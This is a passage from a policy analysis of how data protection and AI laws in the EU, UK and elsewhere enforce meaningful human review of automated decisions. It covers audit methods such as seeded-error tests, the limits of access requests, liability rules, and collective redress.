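| Version | When software may decide alone | Who reviews on request | What an enforcer can act on before anyone asks for a review |
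|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 today | On three grounds: contract, law or explicit consent | A person, for the contract and consent grounds | Any decision outside the three grounds |
| Commission proposal | On the same grounds, with a wider contract ground | A person, for the same two grounds | Any decision outside the grounds, though fewer would be |
| Council draft, June 2026 | On the same grounds, with the wider reading in the preamble | A person, for the same two grounds | Much the same as today, unless courts follow the preamble |
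| UK since February 2026 | Generally, with restrictions on sensitive data | A person | Missing safeguards, or misuse of sensitive data |
| Brazil after 2019 | Generally | A person or a program | Little under the right to review itself |

A company can breach a prohibition simply by making the decision, so the Dutch authority could penalise Uber without showing that any driver had asked for a review and failed to get one.

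If the UK regulator investigated the same conduct under the new law, it would have to find that a safeguard was missing, not just that no person was involved. The company would still be in breach if it failed to tell drivers about the decisions or gave them no way to reach a person, even if no driver had tried. If it had told drivers what had happened and provided an appeal form, the regulator would probably need evidence from drivers who had filled in the form and received no answer or no real review. That evidence would not include drivers who gave up and found other work.

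Supporters of the UK's approach can reply that a prohibition encourages companies to disguise automated decisions. A Dublin bank that admits software refused an applicant has to prove that an exception applies, so it may prefer to have an employee click on each refusal and claim that a person decided. A Belfast bank has less reason to hide the software's role, and once it admits that role, it will find it hard to dispute its duties to inform the applicant and provide human intervention.

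This is probably the best argument for the narrower right, because it could make more automated decisions visible to the people they affect. But the UK law leaves some of the temptation, because its safeguards, like the GDPR's, don't apply when an employee is meaningfully involved.

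## Whether an outsider can tell real review from a rubber stamp

If an employee's meaningful involvement takes a decision outside both laws, every route to enforcement depends on someone outside the company being able to check that the involvement was real. In the 2023 Amsterdam cases, judges had to decide whether Uber's staff had really reviewed the deactivations. Inspectors and auditors face the same question about a bank's credit officers. The question also arises when review happens on request, because an officer can confirm a disputed refusal without opening the payslip the applicant sent in.

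Outsiders can see procedures and logs, but the duty concerns what an overseer is able to do. Suppose two officers at the Dublin bank each confirm 300 refusals on a day when the software makes no mistakes. One reads every file and would have stopped a wrong refusal, while the other keeps each file open for a minute and then clicks. Their logs could be identical because, as Baum and Laux explain, when a system can act without the overseer's approval, watching closely and deciding not to intervene leaves the output unchanged. The two officers differ only in what they would have done if the software had wrongly refused someone.

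### The Dutch and British criteria

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to spell out what real review involves. It consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March and published the final guidance on 23 July. The final version covers people, technology, process and governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Under the guidance, reviewers should consider all relevant factors, have a manageable workload and have genuine authority to override.

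Under the authority's draft, reviewers should be able to consider facts that the software ignores. For example, if software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, a reviewer might see that the worker had been at the dentist. If reviewers cannot make such judgements, the decision may still count as solely automated. Reviewers should also understand roughly how the software reaches its results, and see information in a form that does not push them towards one answer. A risk score in red, for instance, can suggest fraud where there is none. The authority declined to set a minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision.

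These are questions for organisations to ask themselves, and the authority expressly did not offer them as a checklist. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that several respondents wanted to know the document's legal status. In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority presented the final guidance as practical help, so a bank that answers one question badly has not necessarily broken the law. But the guidance may carry more weight than that suggests, since the authority cited it in a letter asking the Dutch tax administration for a plan on how it uses software to select people for checks.

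The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted until 29 May 2026 on draft guidance about the new Articles 22A to 22D. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) lists the draft's criteria for meaningful involvement. Before each decision takes effect, a trained person with the power to alter it must review it and consider the relevant data. These criteria are easier to apply than the Dutch questions. A bank that checked one refusal in ten could not describe all ten as human decisions, and an officer who read Monday's refusals on Friday would be too late if they had already taken effect.

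The ICO has also shown that an outsider can recognise the cruder cases. It spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. Many said their tools merely supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, published by the legal directory Chambers, quotes the ICO's finding that many employers were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" and takes it to mean that they didn't realise they were doing so. An employer that doesn't know it has a problem will probably describe its process frankly, but an employer that expects a fine may not.

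### Evidence an investigator could demand

Most of the criteria correspond to records that a company already keeps or could easily produce. At the Dublin bank, an investigator might ask for the following:

| Criterion | Evidence to demand | Sign of a rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and role | Job descriptions, training records, and a few files for officers to decide without the software | The job description doesn't mention overriding, or officers can't decide a file alone |
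| Time per case | Opening and closing times for every file, and daily targets | Most reviews take less time than reading the file would |
| Information shown | A copy of the officer's screen, and a log of the documents each officer opened | Officers see the score and little else |
| Authority to overrule | The written policy, computer permissions and past overrides | An override needs a manager's approval, but a confirmation doesn't |
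| Consequences of overruling | Appraisals, bonus rules and private interviews with officers | Officers have to justify overrides but not confirmations |

Time records are probably the most useful of these. The Dutch authority suggests going through the process several times with a reviewer to see how long a decision takes. If a careful officer needs four minutes to read an application and the bank statements, and most refusals at the bank take 84 seconds, the bank cannot claim that its officers read everything. Longer times don't prove that they did, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it. Most of the other records in the table can also expose a sham review but can't prove that the reviewer was paying attention.

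Formal authority to override a decision is the easiest sign of real review to fake. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the result, but their handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check changes and staff would have to explain them. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recounts that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. Advisers rarely overrode the software. An investigator who read only the rules would have concluded that they were free to do so, but reading the handbook and talking to a few advisers for an hour would have suggested otherwise.

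Performance targets can have the same effect, and they are usually written down. The EDPS reports that many employees on Australia's Robodebt scheme processed debt notices without properly reviewing them, partly because their targets rewarded volume rather than accuracy.

When the records are ambiguous, the outcome may depend on who has to prove what. The EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone. It offered this as practical advice, not as a reading of the law. The ICO gave a similar warning in 2019, saying that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated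 decision-making* (2019). If a court turned the EDPS's presumption into a rule of evidence, the bank would have to show that its officers' review was real. That seems fair, since the bank holds the records, but a bank with conscientious officers would need some way to prove that they had assessed the system's recommendations.

### Why the override rate is not enough

The most obvious evidence is the override rate, the share of the software's outputs that reviewers change. The Dutch authority reasonably calls it a simple method and a starting point for further investigation. If officers confirmed 75,000 refusals in a year without changing one, the bank would need to explain why. An outsider can learn very little from less extreme rates.

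Suppose three officers each review 1,000 decisions, and each changes 20 of them:

| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the software | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions the officer corrects | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Right decisions the officer spoils | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions left | 0 | 80 | 116 |

Officer A uses software that errs in 2% of cases, and catches every error. Officer B's software errs in 10% of cases, and B catches a fifth of the errors, so 8% of the final decisions are wrong. Officer C uses the same software as B but changes 2% of decisions at random, which leaves more errors than no review would. All three override 2% of decisions, so an inspector who had only the override rates could not tell them apart.

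If officers never overturn a correct decision, the override rate equals the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the officer corrects. This is 2% × 100% for A and 10% × 20% for B. An override rate of 2% therefore doesn't show how often the software is wrong or what share of its errors the officer corrects. Applicants care most about the share of decisions still wrong after review, which is the error rate minus the override rate. The bank may not be able to calculate this, because it may not know its software's error rate.

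Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, since officers could meet it by behaving like C. A high override rate is not reassuring in any case. The EDPS warns in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that a system needing frequent intervention to work correctly has a faulty design and should not be in use.

The bank could measure the remaining errors directly by having experienced lenders decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the software's output or the officer's answer. They would expect to find about 16 errors in 200 of B's decisions and none in 200 of A's. The EDPS checklist includes a milder version, in which auditors analyse a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, covering both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Re-deciding cases shows how good the final decisions are, but not whether the officer's review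 made them good, because an officer who never looked at the cases would also do well if the software were excellent.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

A seeded-error test measures the officer's catch rate directly. At the Dublin bank, an auditor could invent 60 loan applicants who clearly qualify, make the software refuse them, and mix these refusals into the officer's ordinary work over a month. An officer who checks 300 files a day sees about 6,000 in a month of 20 working days, so the planted errors would make up 1% of the files, or about three a day. The auditor would then count how many the officer catches.

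If the officer catches 12 of the 60, the measured catch rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance, of about 12% to 32%. For an officer who catches all 60, the interval is about 94% to 100%. These ranges are far apart, so one month's test would easily distinguish B from A.

The result also lets an outsider use the override rate to estimate how many wrong decisions remain. If an officer changes 2% of decisions, never changes a correct one, and catches between 12% and 32% of errors, the software's error rate must be roughly 6% to 17%. After the officer's corrections, about 4% to 15% of decisions are still wrong. An officer who also changes 2% of decisions but catches at least 94% of errors leaves at most about 0.1% wrong.

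A much smaller test would be of little use. If the auditor planted ten errors and the officer caught two, the interval would run from about 6% to 51%, which covers both a nearly useless reviewer and a mediocre one.

These calculations rest on assumptions that a bank could dispute, or exploit:

- **The planted errors resemble the real ones.** The Dutch draft gives the example of a misplaced comma that produces an absurdly large amount, which any reviewer would notice. A score that quietly marks down people who have recently moved to Ireland is much harder to spot.
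- **Each planted case has a right answer.** This is plausible for an applicant with a high income and no debts. Lenders would disagree about many borderline files, so the test has to leave them out, though careful judgement may matter most there.
- **The results are independent of one another.** If five officers each get 12 planted errors, a total of 12 catches could mean that one officer caught everything and four caught nothing. The interval for the whole team would then mislead, and the auditor should report each officer separately.
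- **The officers work as they normally do.** A bank that knows the test is in March can bring in extra staff for March.

An auditor concerned about discrimination would have to plant biased refusals in the test as well as forged payslips, because a team could catch every forgery and still let biased refusals through. The EDPS describes experiments on hiring and lending decisions that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Some participants received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

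The simplest way to cheat is to override every refusal. An officer who did this would catch all 60 errors, so the test must also include applicants the bank should refuse, and the auditor must count how many of them the officer approves. Staff might also learn to recognise the invented applicants, for instance by their unusually short credit histories. A bank that runs its own tests could plant easy errors, or run five tests and publish the best. Most of this becomes harder if an outsider writes the cases, chooses the dates, registers each test in advance and compares the time officers spend on each file during the test with the time they spend during the rest of the year.

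Testing can also make reviews worse. The Dutch authority warns that monitored reviewers may be less willing to question the software openly. If the bank disciplined an officer for missing 48 planted errors when the more likely cause was the 84 seconds, it would repeat the scapegoating that critics of human oversight complain about. A poor result should count against the bank. The planted files have to belong to invented people so that no real applicant is harmed.

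A review that an applicant requests needs a different test, because its value lies partly in letting the applicant submit new evidence. An auditor could pose as an applicant with a false debt on record, receive the automatic refusal, ask for a review and send in proof that the debt belonged to someone else. If the bank confirmed the refusal without mentioning the proof, the auditor could conclude without statistics that the review was a rubber stamp.

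### Whether anyone requires such tests

Regulators have begun to recommend planted errors, at least for internal use. In its 2025 draft guidance, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggested recurring "mystery-shopping", in which an organisation introduces misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers detect them. The final guidance includes override rates among the measures organisations should monitor, according to Digital Policy Alert.

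The EDPS went into more detail in its checklist of May 2026. It recommends regularly planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond to each. It would also have organisations:

- track how many errors reviewers detect and how often they override the system;
- periodically test their decisions without the software;
- limit each reviewer's workload per shift;
- commission an independent audit that covers the reviewers' role.

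The EDPS checklist covers nearly everything needed to find out whether oversight works. But the EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves, and expressly did not design it as a formal test of compliance. It sets no pass mark, so an EU agency whose staff caught 12 of 60 planted errors could record the result and mark the item complete.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm. In the first, people take over when a system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In the second, they detect its errors and decide whether to override them. In the third, they correct wrong outputs and trust right ones well enough that people and system together outperform either alone. A seeded-error test measures error detection, and adding correct refusals gives some idea of whether the officer also trusts the software when it is right.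 Neither version of the test shows whether staff could take over if the software failed altogether.

Technical standards could matter more than any of this guidance. Under the AI Act, if a provider follows an official European standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for drafting these standards, and their choices for Article 14 will affect what a supplier has to prove. If a standard required only a description of the oversight measures, the company that built the Dublin bank's software could comply with a well-written manual. If it required trials in which typical users face planted errors, the bank would at least learn how many errors people can catch with that screen.

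Even a demanding standard for Article 14 would not cover the bank's staffing. A supplier could run its trial with rested, well-trained volunteers who have ten minutes for each file, so someone would have to repeat the trial at the bank.

### Bauer's alternative: a promise to pay

Bauer doubts that a regulator can verify an overseer's ability any better than a client can, and turns to contracts instead. In Bauer's 2026 model, a provider vouches for its human oversight by promising to pay a client if the AI fails and the overseers don't correct the result, provided the client can prove the failure.

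Suppose a piece of work is worth €10,000 and the client can prove only half of all failures. To compensate the client fully on average, the provider must promise at least €20,000 for each proven failure. Suppose also that the AI fails in 10% of cases. Competent overseers correct nine in ten of these failures, so 1% of cases end in failure and the provider expects to pay €100 per case (1% × 50% × €20,000). If overseers hardly look, they correct only one in ten, so 9% of cases end in failure and the expected payment is €900. The promise is therefore nine times as expensive for a provider with sham oversight, and the client can learn something about providers' oversight from which of them are willing to make it.

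The promise works only if the provider has the money and a court will enforce an agreed payment for breach of contract that is larger than the client's loss. Since the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in *Cavendish v Makdessi*, English courts have enforced such payments unless they are out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Keeping competent human overseers available might count as such an interest. Bauer's difficulty is that the argument is circular. Courts are likely to recognise the interest only if they see a market in which clients pay for real oversight, but that market can develop only if courts enforce the larger payments. If courts award just the €10,000 loss, the promise is no evidence of real oversight, no market appears, and courts have no reason to start enforcing the larger payments.

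In Bauer's model, this unhelpful outcome can always sustain itself, while a better one is possible only under some legal and market conditions. If insurers withdrew enough cover for long enough, the better outcome could collapse, and restoring the cover would not bring it back. This concern is plausible, since insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Bauer had part of the reasoning checked by computer, which establishes that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that courts behave as the model assumes. Bauer calibrated the numbers from legal sources rather than estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised the interest in question.

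Bauer discloses two commercial interests, neither of which makes the argument wrong. The compliance firm could gain business if companies came to see oversight as something to guarantee by contract, and a practitioners' book draws on this line of work.

For the Dublin applicant, the larger problem is proof. A bank rarely learns that someone it refused would have repaid the loan, whereas a client usually notices when a bridge design or a legal opinion fails. If the bank could prove only one wrong refusal in a hundred, the promised payment would have to be a hundred times the loss, which no court is likely to enforce and few suppliers could afford. Proof becomes even harder if the bank checks the software with a tool built on the same AI model, since both may make the same mistakes. Any payment would also go to the bank rather than to the applicant.

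A contract could avoid some of this by tying payment to a test in which an independent auditor plants errors. An oversight contractor might promise to refund its fee if its reviewers caught fewer than 90% of them. Failure would then be easy to establish, and the refund would not need to be many times anyone's loss.

### Results that would answer the question

The best evidence of how far outsiders can rely on documents would be published test results from real review teams. Suppose a regulator scored 20 banks on their documents, using criteria such as training, time per case and freedom to overrule the AI, and then planted the same 60 errors in each bank's cases. If the banks with good scores caught about 50 errors and those with poor scores about ten, a judge could reasonably treat the paperwork as evidence of real review. If both groups caught about 20, good paperwork would show only that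 a bank had tried, and a court would need test results before accepting that anyone could have stopped a bad refusal.

A regulator could also test one team twice, before and after the bank raised the time per file from 84 seconds to ten minutes. A large improvement would support ordering banks to hire more reviewers. If the team did not improve, the money would be better spent on the software or reviewing disputed cases.

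The data protection authorities' 2027 action on recruitment would be a good occasion to try this. An authority could invent 60 well-qualified candidates, arrange for an employer's software to reject them, and count how many a recruiter reinstated. The count would be zero at a retailer where nobody opens the rejected applications.

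## Whether affected people can find out and bring a case

An authority that invents 60 candidates knows which rejections are wrong, but a real candidate knows only that the retailer turned her down. Many people in her position never suspect the software. To get a hearing, those who do must also know that they can object, obtain the employer's records and find the money for a case.

### How many people know about the right

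The most detailed evidence comes from the Netherlands. In April 2025 the research firm Invior sent an online questionnaire to 10,000 members of its citizens' panel for the Dutch data protection authority, which published the results a year later. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights* (2026) reports that 1,480 people completed the questionnaire. Of these, 37% did not know about the right to human intervention in automated decisions, while 89% knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data.

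The true share of people unaware of the right is probably higher than 37%. Only 15% of the panel members answered, and they may be more interested in such subjects than other people. Invior weighted the results by age and gender, which would not correct for that. The questionnaire also listed an invented right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% of respondents believed it was real, so some of those who recognised the genuine right may have been guessing. Digital skill did not seem to help, since 40% of the most skilled group thought they did not have the genuine right.

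Knowing about the right is little use to someone who doesn't suspect that software was involved in a decision. Invior described to respondents a person whom several large companies had rejected, and only 39% thought an algorithm was a likely cause. For a long-standing applicant for social housing who was never invited to a viewing, the figure was 36%. The housing example came from a real case, in which a man named Jason requested his data and discovered that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him at the first stage.

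About one in five respondents (roughly 280 people) said an organisation had made an adverse decision about them that it could not explain. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% contacted the data protection authority and 39% complained to nobody. Of those who did not complain, 31% did not know they could and 27% did not know where or how. These last two percentages are based on only about 110 people.

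The 44% complaint rate is much higher than the 0.2% appeal rate among patients given in the *Lokken* complaint. But people are more likely to remember a decision they contested, and the question covered any unexplained decision, whether or not software made it. The rate must be much lower for decisions that people don't recognise as automated.

### Which laws require notice

Several laws oblige organisations to tell people about automated decisions, but some of these duties end once a person takes a meaningful part.

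| Law | Whom the organisation must tell | Does it cover software that only assists? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | People facing solely automated decisions under Article 22 | No | Now |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | People facing significant solely automated decisions | No | Since February 2026 |
| California's privacy rules | People facing significant decisions, such as those on jobs or housing | Only if it substantially replaces human judgement | Existing users of the technology must comply by 1 January 2027 |
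| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms such as Uber | Yes | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | People about whom a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions | Yes | From 2 December 2027 |

If the Dublin bank claims that an officer took a real part in the refusal, it can argue that the GDPR's duty to disclose automated decisions does not apply. The applicant might then have to prove that the officer's part was a sham before she is entitled to the notice that would have made her suspicious.

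Even where the duty applies, organisations usually meet it with a privacy statement that few people read. The Dutch authority's draft guidelines of April 2026 would go further. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) says that they concern fully automated decisions and would have organisations give a general explanation in advance and a personal one on request, covering the data used, the main steps and how the data led to the result. Organisations would also have to tell people that they can ask for human intervention and challenge the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation*.

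Public bodies are not always more open. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) concluded that the country's ten largest municipalities told residents too little about their algorithms. It used public documents, the national algorithm register and a freedom of information request for impact assessments. Eight of the ten municipalities missed the legal deadline for answering the request.

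Platform workers have the strongest right to notice, at least on paper. Under the Platform Work Directive, a platform must tell workers about software that makes or supports significant decisions about them. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons and review the decision if asked. Two days before the deadline for national laws, Human Rights Watch was still urging governments to adopt them (*EU*, 2026).

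Most workers do not work through platforms. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out that the directive, the AI Act and the GDPR each leave out some of the tools used to manage staff in conventional jobs. They want the Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act to guarantee independent human review and to keep employers responsible for software they buy.

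### Obtaining the records

Anyone can make an access request, as Jason did. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them, and it has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex. The Dutch authority found that organisations regularly answered late or not at all, and it opened a formal investigation in early 2026, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026).

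The right of access has nevertheless worked better than most data rights. *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, a report on ten EU countries from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, found that data rights at work generally go unenforced, but that the right of access was an exception in several of those countries. It describes workers using access requests as a substitute for discovery, the procedure that forces the parties to a lawsuit to hand over documents. When an Italian court first recognised a platform worker as an employee, the worker had obtained some of the evidence through an access request.

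An access request could also help to show that human review was only a formality. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer could ask when and why staff had consulted his data, though not normally who they were. The Dublin applicant could ask the same about her file. If nobody had opened it before the refusal was sent, she would have most of what she needed to prove her case. But she is entitled only to her own data, so the request would not reveal that the officer had checked 299 other files that day.

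Companies often answer such requests by citing trade secrets. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them should not lead a company to refuse all information. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, when a company claims secrecy, an authority or court must weigh that claim against the person's interest in access. This is a reasonable compromise for claimants who get that far, but someone who receives two vague paragraphs and a reference to trade secrets may not realise that an authority or court can overrule the company.

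### Articles 86 and 85 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation for most of the listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, but not for critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Since the GDPR now entitles people to an explanation of solely automated decisions, Article 86 will matter most where an employee made the decision with the help of an AI system.

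This weakens the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, but Article 86 does not expressly entitle the applicant to the logs or to proof of how long the officer spent on the review.

It is also unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. The postponement to December 2027 seems to cover the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a later chapter that was due to apply from August 2026. The bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed classification rules apply.

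A rejected applicant has weaker rights when she complains to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the EU AI Act than when she complains to a data protection authority under the GDPR. The data protection authority has to tell her about the progress or outcome within three months, and she can take it to court if it doesn't. Article 85 sets no such deadline. A complaint under it might lead to an inspection that helps other applicants without changing the decision to reject her.

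### The proposal to limit access requests

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer could argue that a worker seeking evidence for an employment dispute has such a purpose.

Employers say that some people misuse the right. The German employers' confederation, BDA, argues in its *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (2026) that a clearly defined right with workable procedures would prevent abuse while still protecting employees. A small firm has a fair complaint if it has to search ten years of emails because a former employee wants a larger settlement. But the employee may want it because the firm treated them unlawfully, and the emails may be the only proof.

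Verfassungsblog's *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025) calls the proposal a near-verbatim copy of industry demands. The EDPB and EDPS also objected, because under the Court of Justice's case law people do not need a data protection purpose to request their data. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they welcomed a clearer definition of abuse, provided it depended on abusive intention. That would be a better test, because it would cover a worker who sends the same request every week to annoy a manager but not one who wants to know why an account was closed.

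Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, writing for the European Trade Union Institute, examined how four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim might have gone under the proposed rules. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports their conclusion that workers might have to make narrower requests, challenge refusals or hire a lawyer to get records they can now simply ask for.

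The Amsterdam cases against Uber and Ola were among the four. Under the proposal, Uber could have questioned why the drivers wanted their data. Turki reports that in the deactivation case, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention in its decisions about three of the four drivers. Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. The different finding for the fourth driver may explain why accounts of the judgment differ.

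The study is limited because it relies on predictions of how courts would read a text that is not yet law. It also uses cases that workers or regulators had won, which show what the proposal could put at risk but not how often people misuse access requests. Its main point still seems right. A company that can refuse a request because of the requester's purpose gains time even if a court later disagrees, and a worker without wages may not be able to wait.

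Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* warns that requests supported by trade unions could also be affected. If a union helps 200 warehouse workers ask for their productivity scores so that it can use the answers in bargaining, the employer could call the requests abusive for that reason, even though together the answers might reveal a pattern that no single worker could see.

### Who has to prove the harm, and who pays

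Someone who obtains the records still has to show that the breach caused a loss. The Commission tried to make this easier in 2022 with a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have worked as follows:

1. A claimant with a plausible case could ask a court to order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence.
2. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care. The company could try to rebut this.
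3. If the claimant established a breach, and it was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court could presume that it had.
4. The claimant would still have to prove that the output caused the damage.

Suppose a Dublin bank refused a woman a loan using software that had no working override, in breach of Article 14 of the AI Act. Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, she might not have had to prove that an officer able to override the software would have approved the loan. She would still have needed a national law that compensates people for a refused loan, because the directive would not have added any new kind of damage that people could claim for. The Commission abandoned the proposal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

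Member states must apply the revised Product Liability Directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order disclosure of evidence while protecting trade secrets. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

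The Dublin applicant needs these tools, but she can't use them. The directive compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Its preamble states that purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not by themselves grounds for a claim. A European patient in Gene Lokken's position might have a case if defective software ended his treatment early and his injuries got worse, but a person wrongly refused a loan, a job or a flat generally would not.

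She could instead claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers distress as well as financial loss. The Court of Justice has held that the harm need not be serious, though the claimant must prove that it exists. But if a court would award her €500 and a lawyer would cost €3,000, she would be unwise to sue alone unless she was confident of recovering her legal costs. If an association brought the case for 2,000 people at a total cost of €200,000, it would spend €100 per person.

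### Complaints and lawsuits by associations

Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them. The 171 French drivers reached the Dutch authority in roughly this way, through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. But an organisation that needs authorisation must first find people who know they have a grievance.

EU countries may also let associations act without authorisation, though not to claim compensation under that article. In a 2022 case brought by German consumer groups against Meta, the Court of Justice confirmed that an association could sue without naming a particular victim. This suits automated decisions because an association could read a lender's description of its own process, conclude that no person took part, and ask a court to stop the process.

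The EU's Representative Actions Directive goes further for consumers. Approved organisations can seek an order to stop a breach, and compensation or another remedy for the people it affected. The directive covers breaches of the GDPR and, since the AI Act was added to its list, breaches of that Act too. noyb is approved to bring such actions in Ireland, so it could in principle bring one against the Dublin bank. The directive does not cover job applicants or benefit claimants, because they are not acting as consumers. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung recommends making it easier for workers' representatives to act on their behalf.

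Lack of money also limits these actions. An association that seeks only an order to stop a practice gets no share of any compensation, and Irish law largely forbids outside investors from funding lawsuits for profit. The association will therefore choose a few cases, probably against famous companies, and may never pursue a medium-sized lender that uses the same software.

The United Kingdom makes it harder to act on behalf of affected people. It did not adopt the option of letting associations complain about data protection breaches without those people's authorisation. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court also blocked a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users because the claimant had not shown what damage each one suffered. People refused by the same software would face a similar problem if someone sued on behalf of them all.

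### The Joint Committee's findings in the United Kingdom

In its September 2026 report, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many laws apply to AI and many regulators have some responsibility for it, but no body coordinates them, so some people harmed by AI cannot get redress. The committee also criticised the fact that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find or prevent a fault.

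The Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that secrecy about AI and a lack of effective ways to challenge decisions endangered the right to a remedy. It added that simply having a "human in the loop" did not amount to meaningful involvement.

Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations. The committee wants an AI Bill that would:

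- require organisations to disclose when they use AI with significant effects on people, and to explain what they use it for;
- place duties to prevent harm on developers as well as users;
- require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights;
- create a single regulator that could receive concerns and punish breaches.

The duty to disclose would probably help individuals most, especially if it covered software that only assists a decision, which Article 22C does not cover. A single regulator would spare people having to work out whom to approach. At least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities for AI, and Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that they asked for more money and closer cooperation. A new regulator without enough staff might not investigate the complaints it received.

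The government had until 14 November 2026 to respond. It missed that deadline, according to the *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation*, which the campaign group Open Rights Group published on 1 December 2026.

### Better access or action without a complainant

The Dutch survey allows a rough comparison between helping individuals complain and letting an institution act for them. If a lender wrongly refused 1,000 people and they behaved like the survey's respondents, about 440 would complain to it. If half of them succeeded, 220 would get a correct decision.

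Suppose a clear notice in every refusal persuades everyone to complain who stayed silent because they didn't know that they could, or how. They are 58% of the 39% who complained to nobody, or about 226 more people, assuming nobody gave both reasons. If half of them also succeed, the notice helps 113 people. An authority that made the lender reopen every refusal could help all 780 people whom complaints had not already helped. It would help more people on average than the notice if its chance of investigating this lender were above about 14% (113 divided by 780).

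Few lenders face close to a one-in-seven chance of such an investigation, so for most lenders a better notice would help more people. But this calculation overstates the notice's benefit, because it assumes that people complain as often as the survey's respondents said they did. If only 2% complained now and the notice doubled that, it would help ten people, and the authority would help more people than that with only about a 1% chance of investigating.

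Who can find a mistake also depends on what kind it is. If a credit file contains somebody else's debt, the applicant is probably the only person who can spot it, and a sample of the bank's records may not reveal it. But if software gives lower scores to everyone who has recently moved to Ireland, each applicant sees only one plausible refusal, so an authority or association has a much better chance of finding the cause.

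Regulators and associations could close more of the enforcement gap by acting without a complainant in recruitment and other areas where people rarely recognise that a decision was automated. But they still need some idea of where to look. The Dutch authority investigated Uber after drivers noticed that their accounts had been closed, and the error in Jason's case was discovered because he asked for his data. If the EU restricts access requests, regulators and associations will lose some of their best leads and the people who supply them.

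## Whether orders and fines change what organisations do

Suppose the Irish authority follows one of those leads to the Dublin bank, finds that nobody reviewed the bank's refusals, and fines it €50 million. The applicant still has no loan, and the bank owes nothing until a court confirms the fine. Other lenders might hire more reviewers when they read about the case, or they might wait for the outcome of the bank's appeal.

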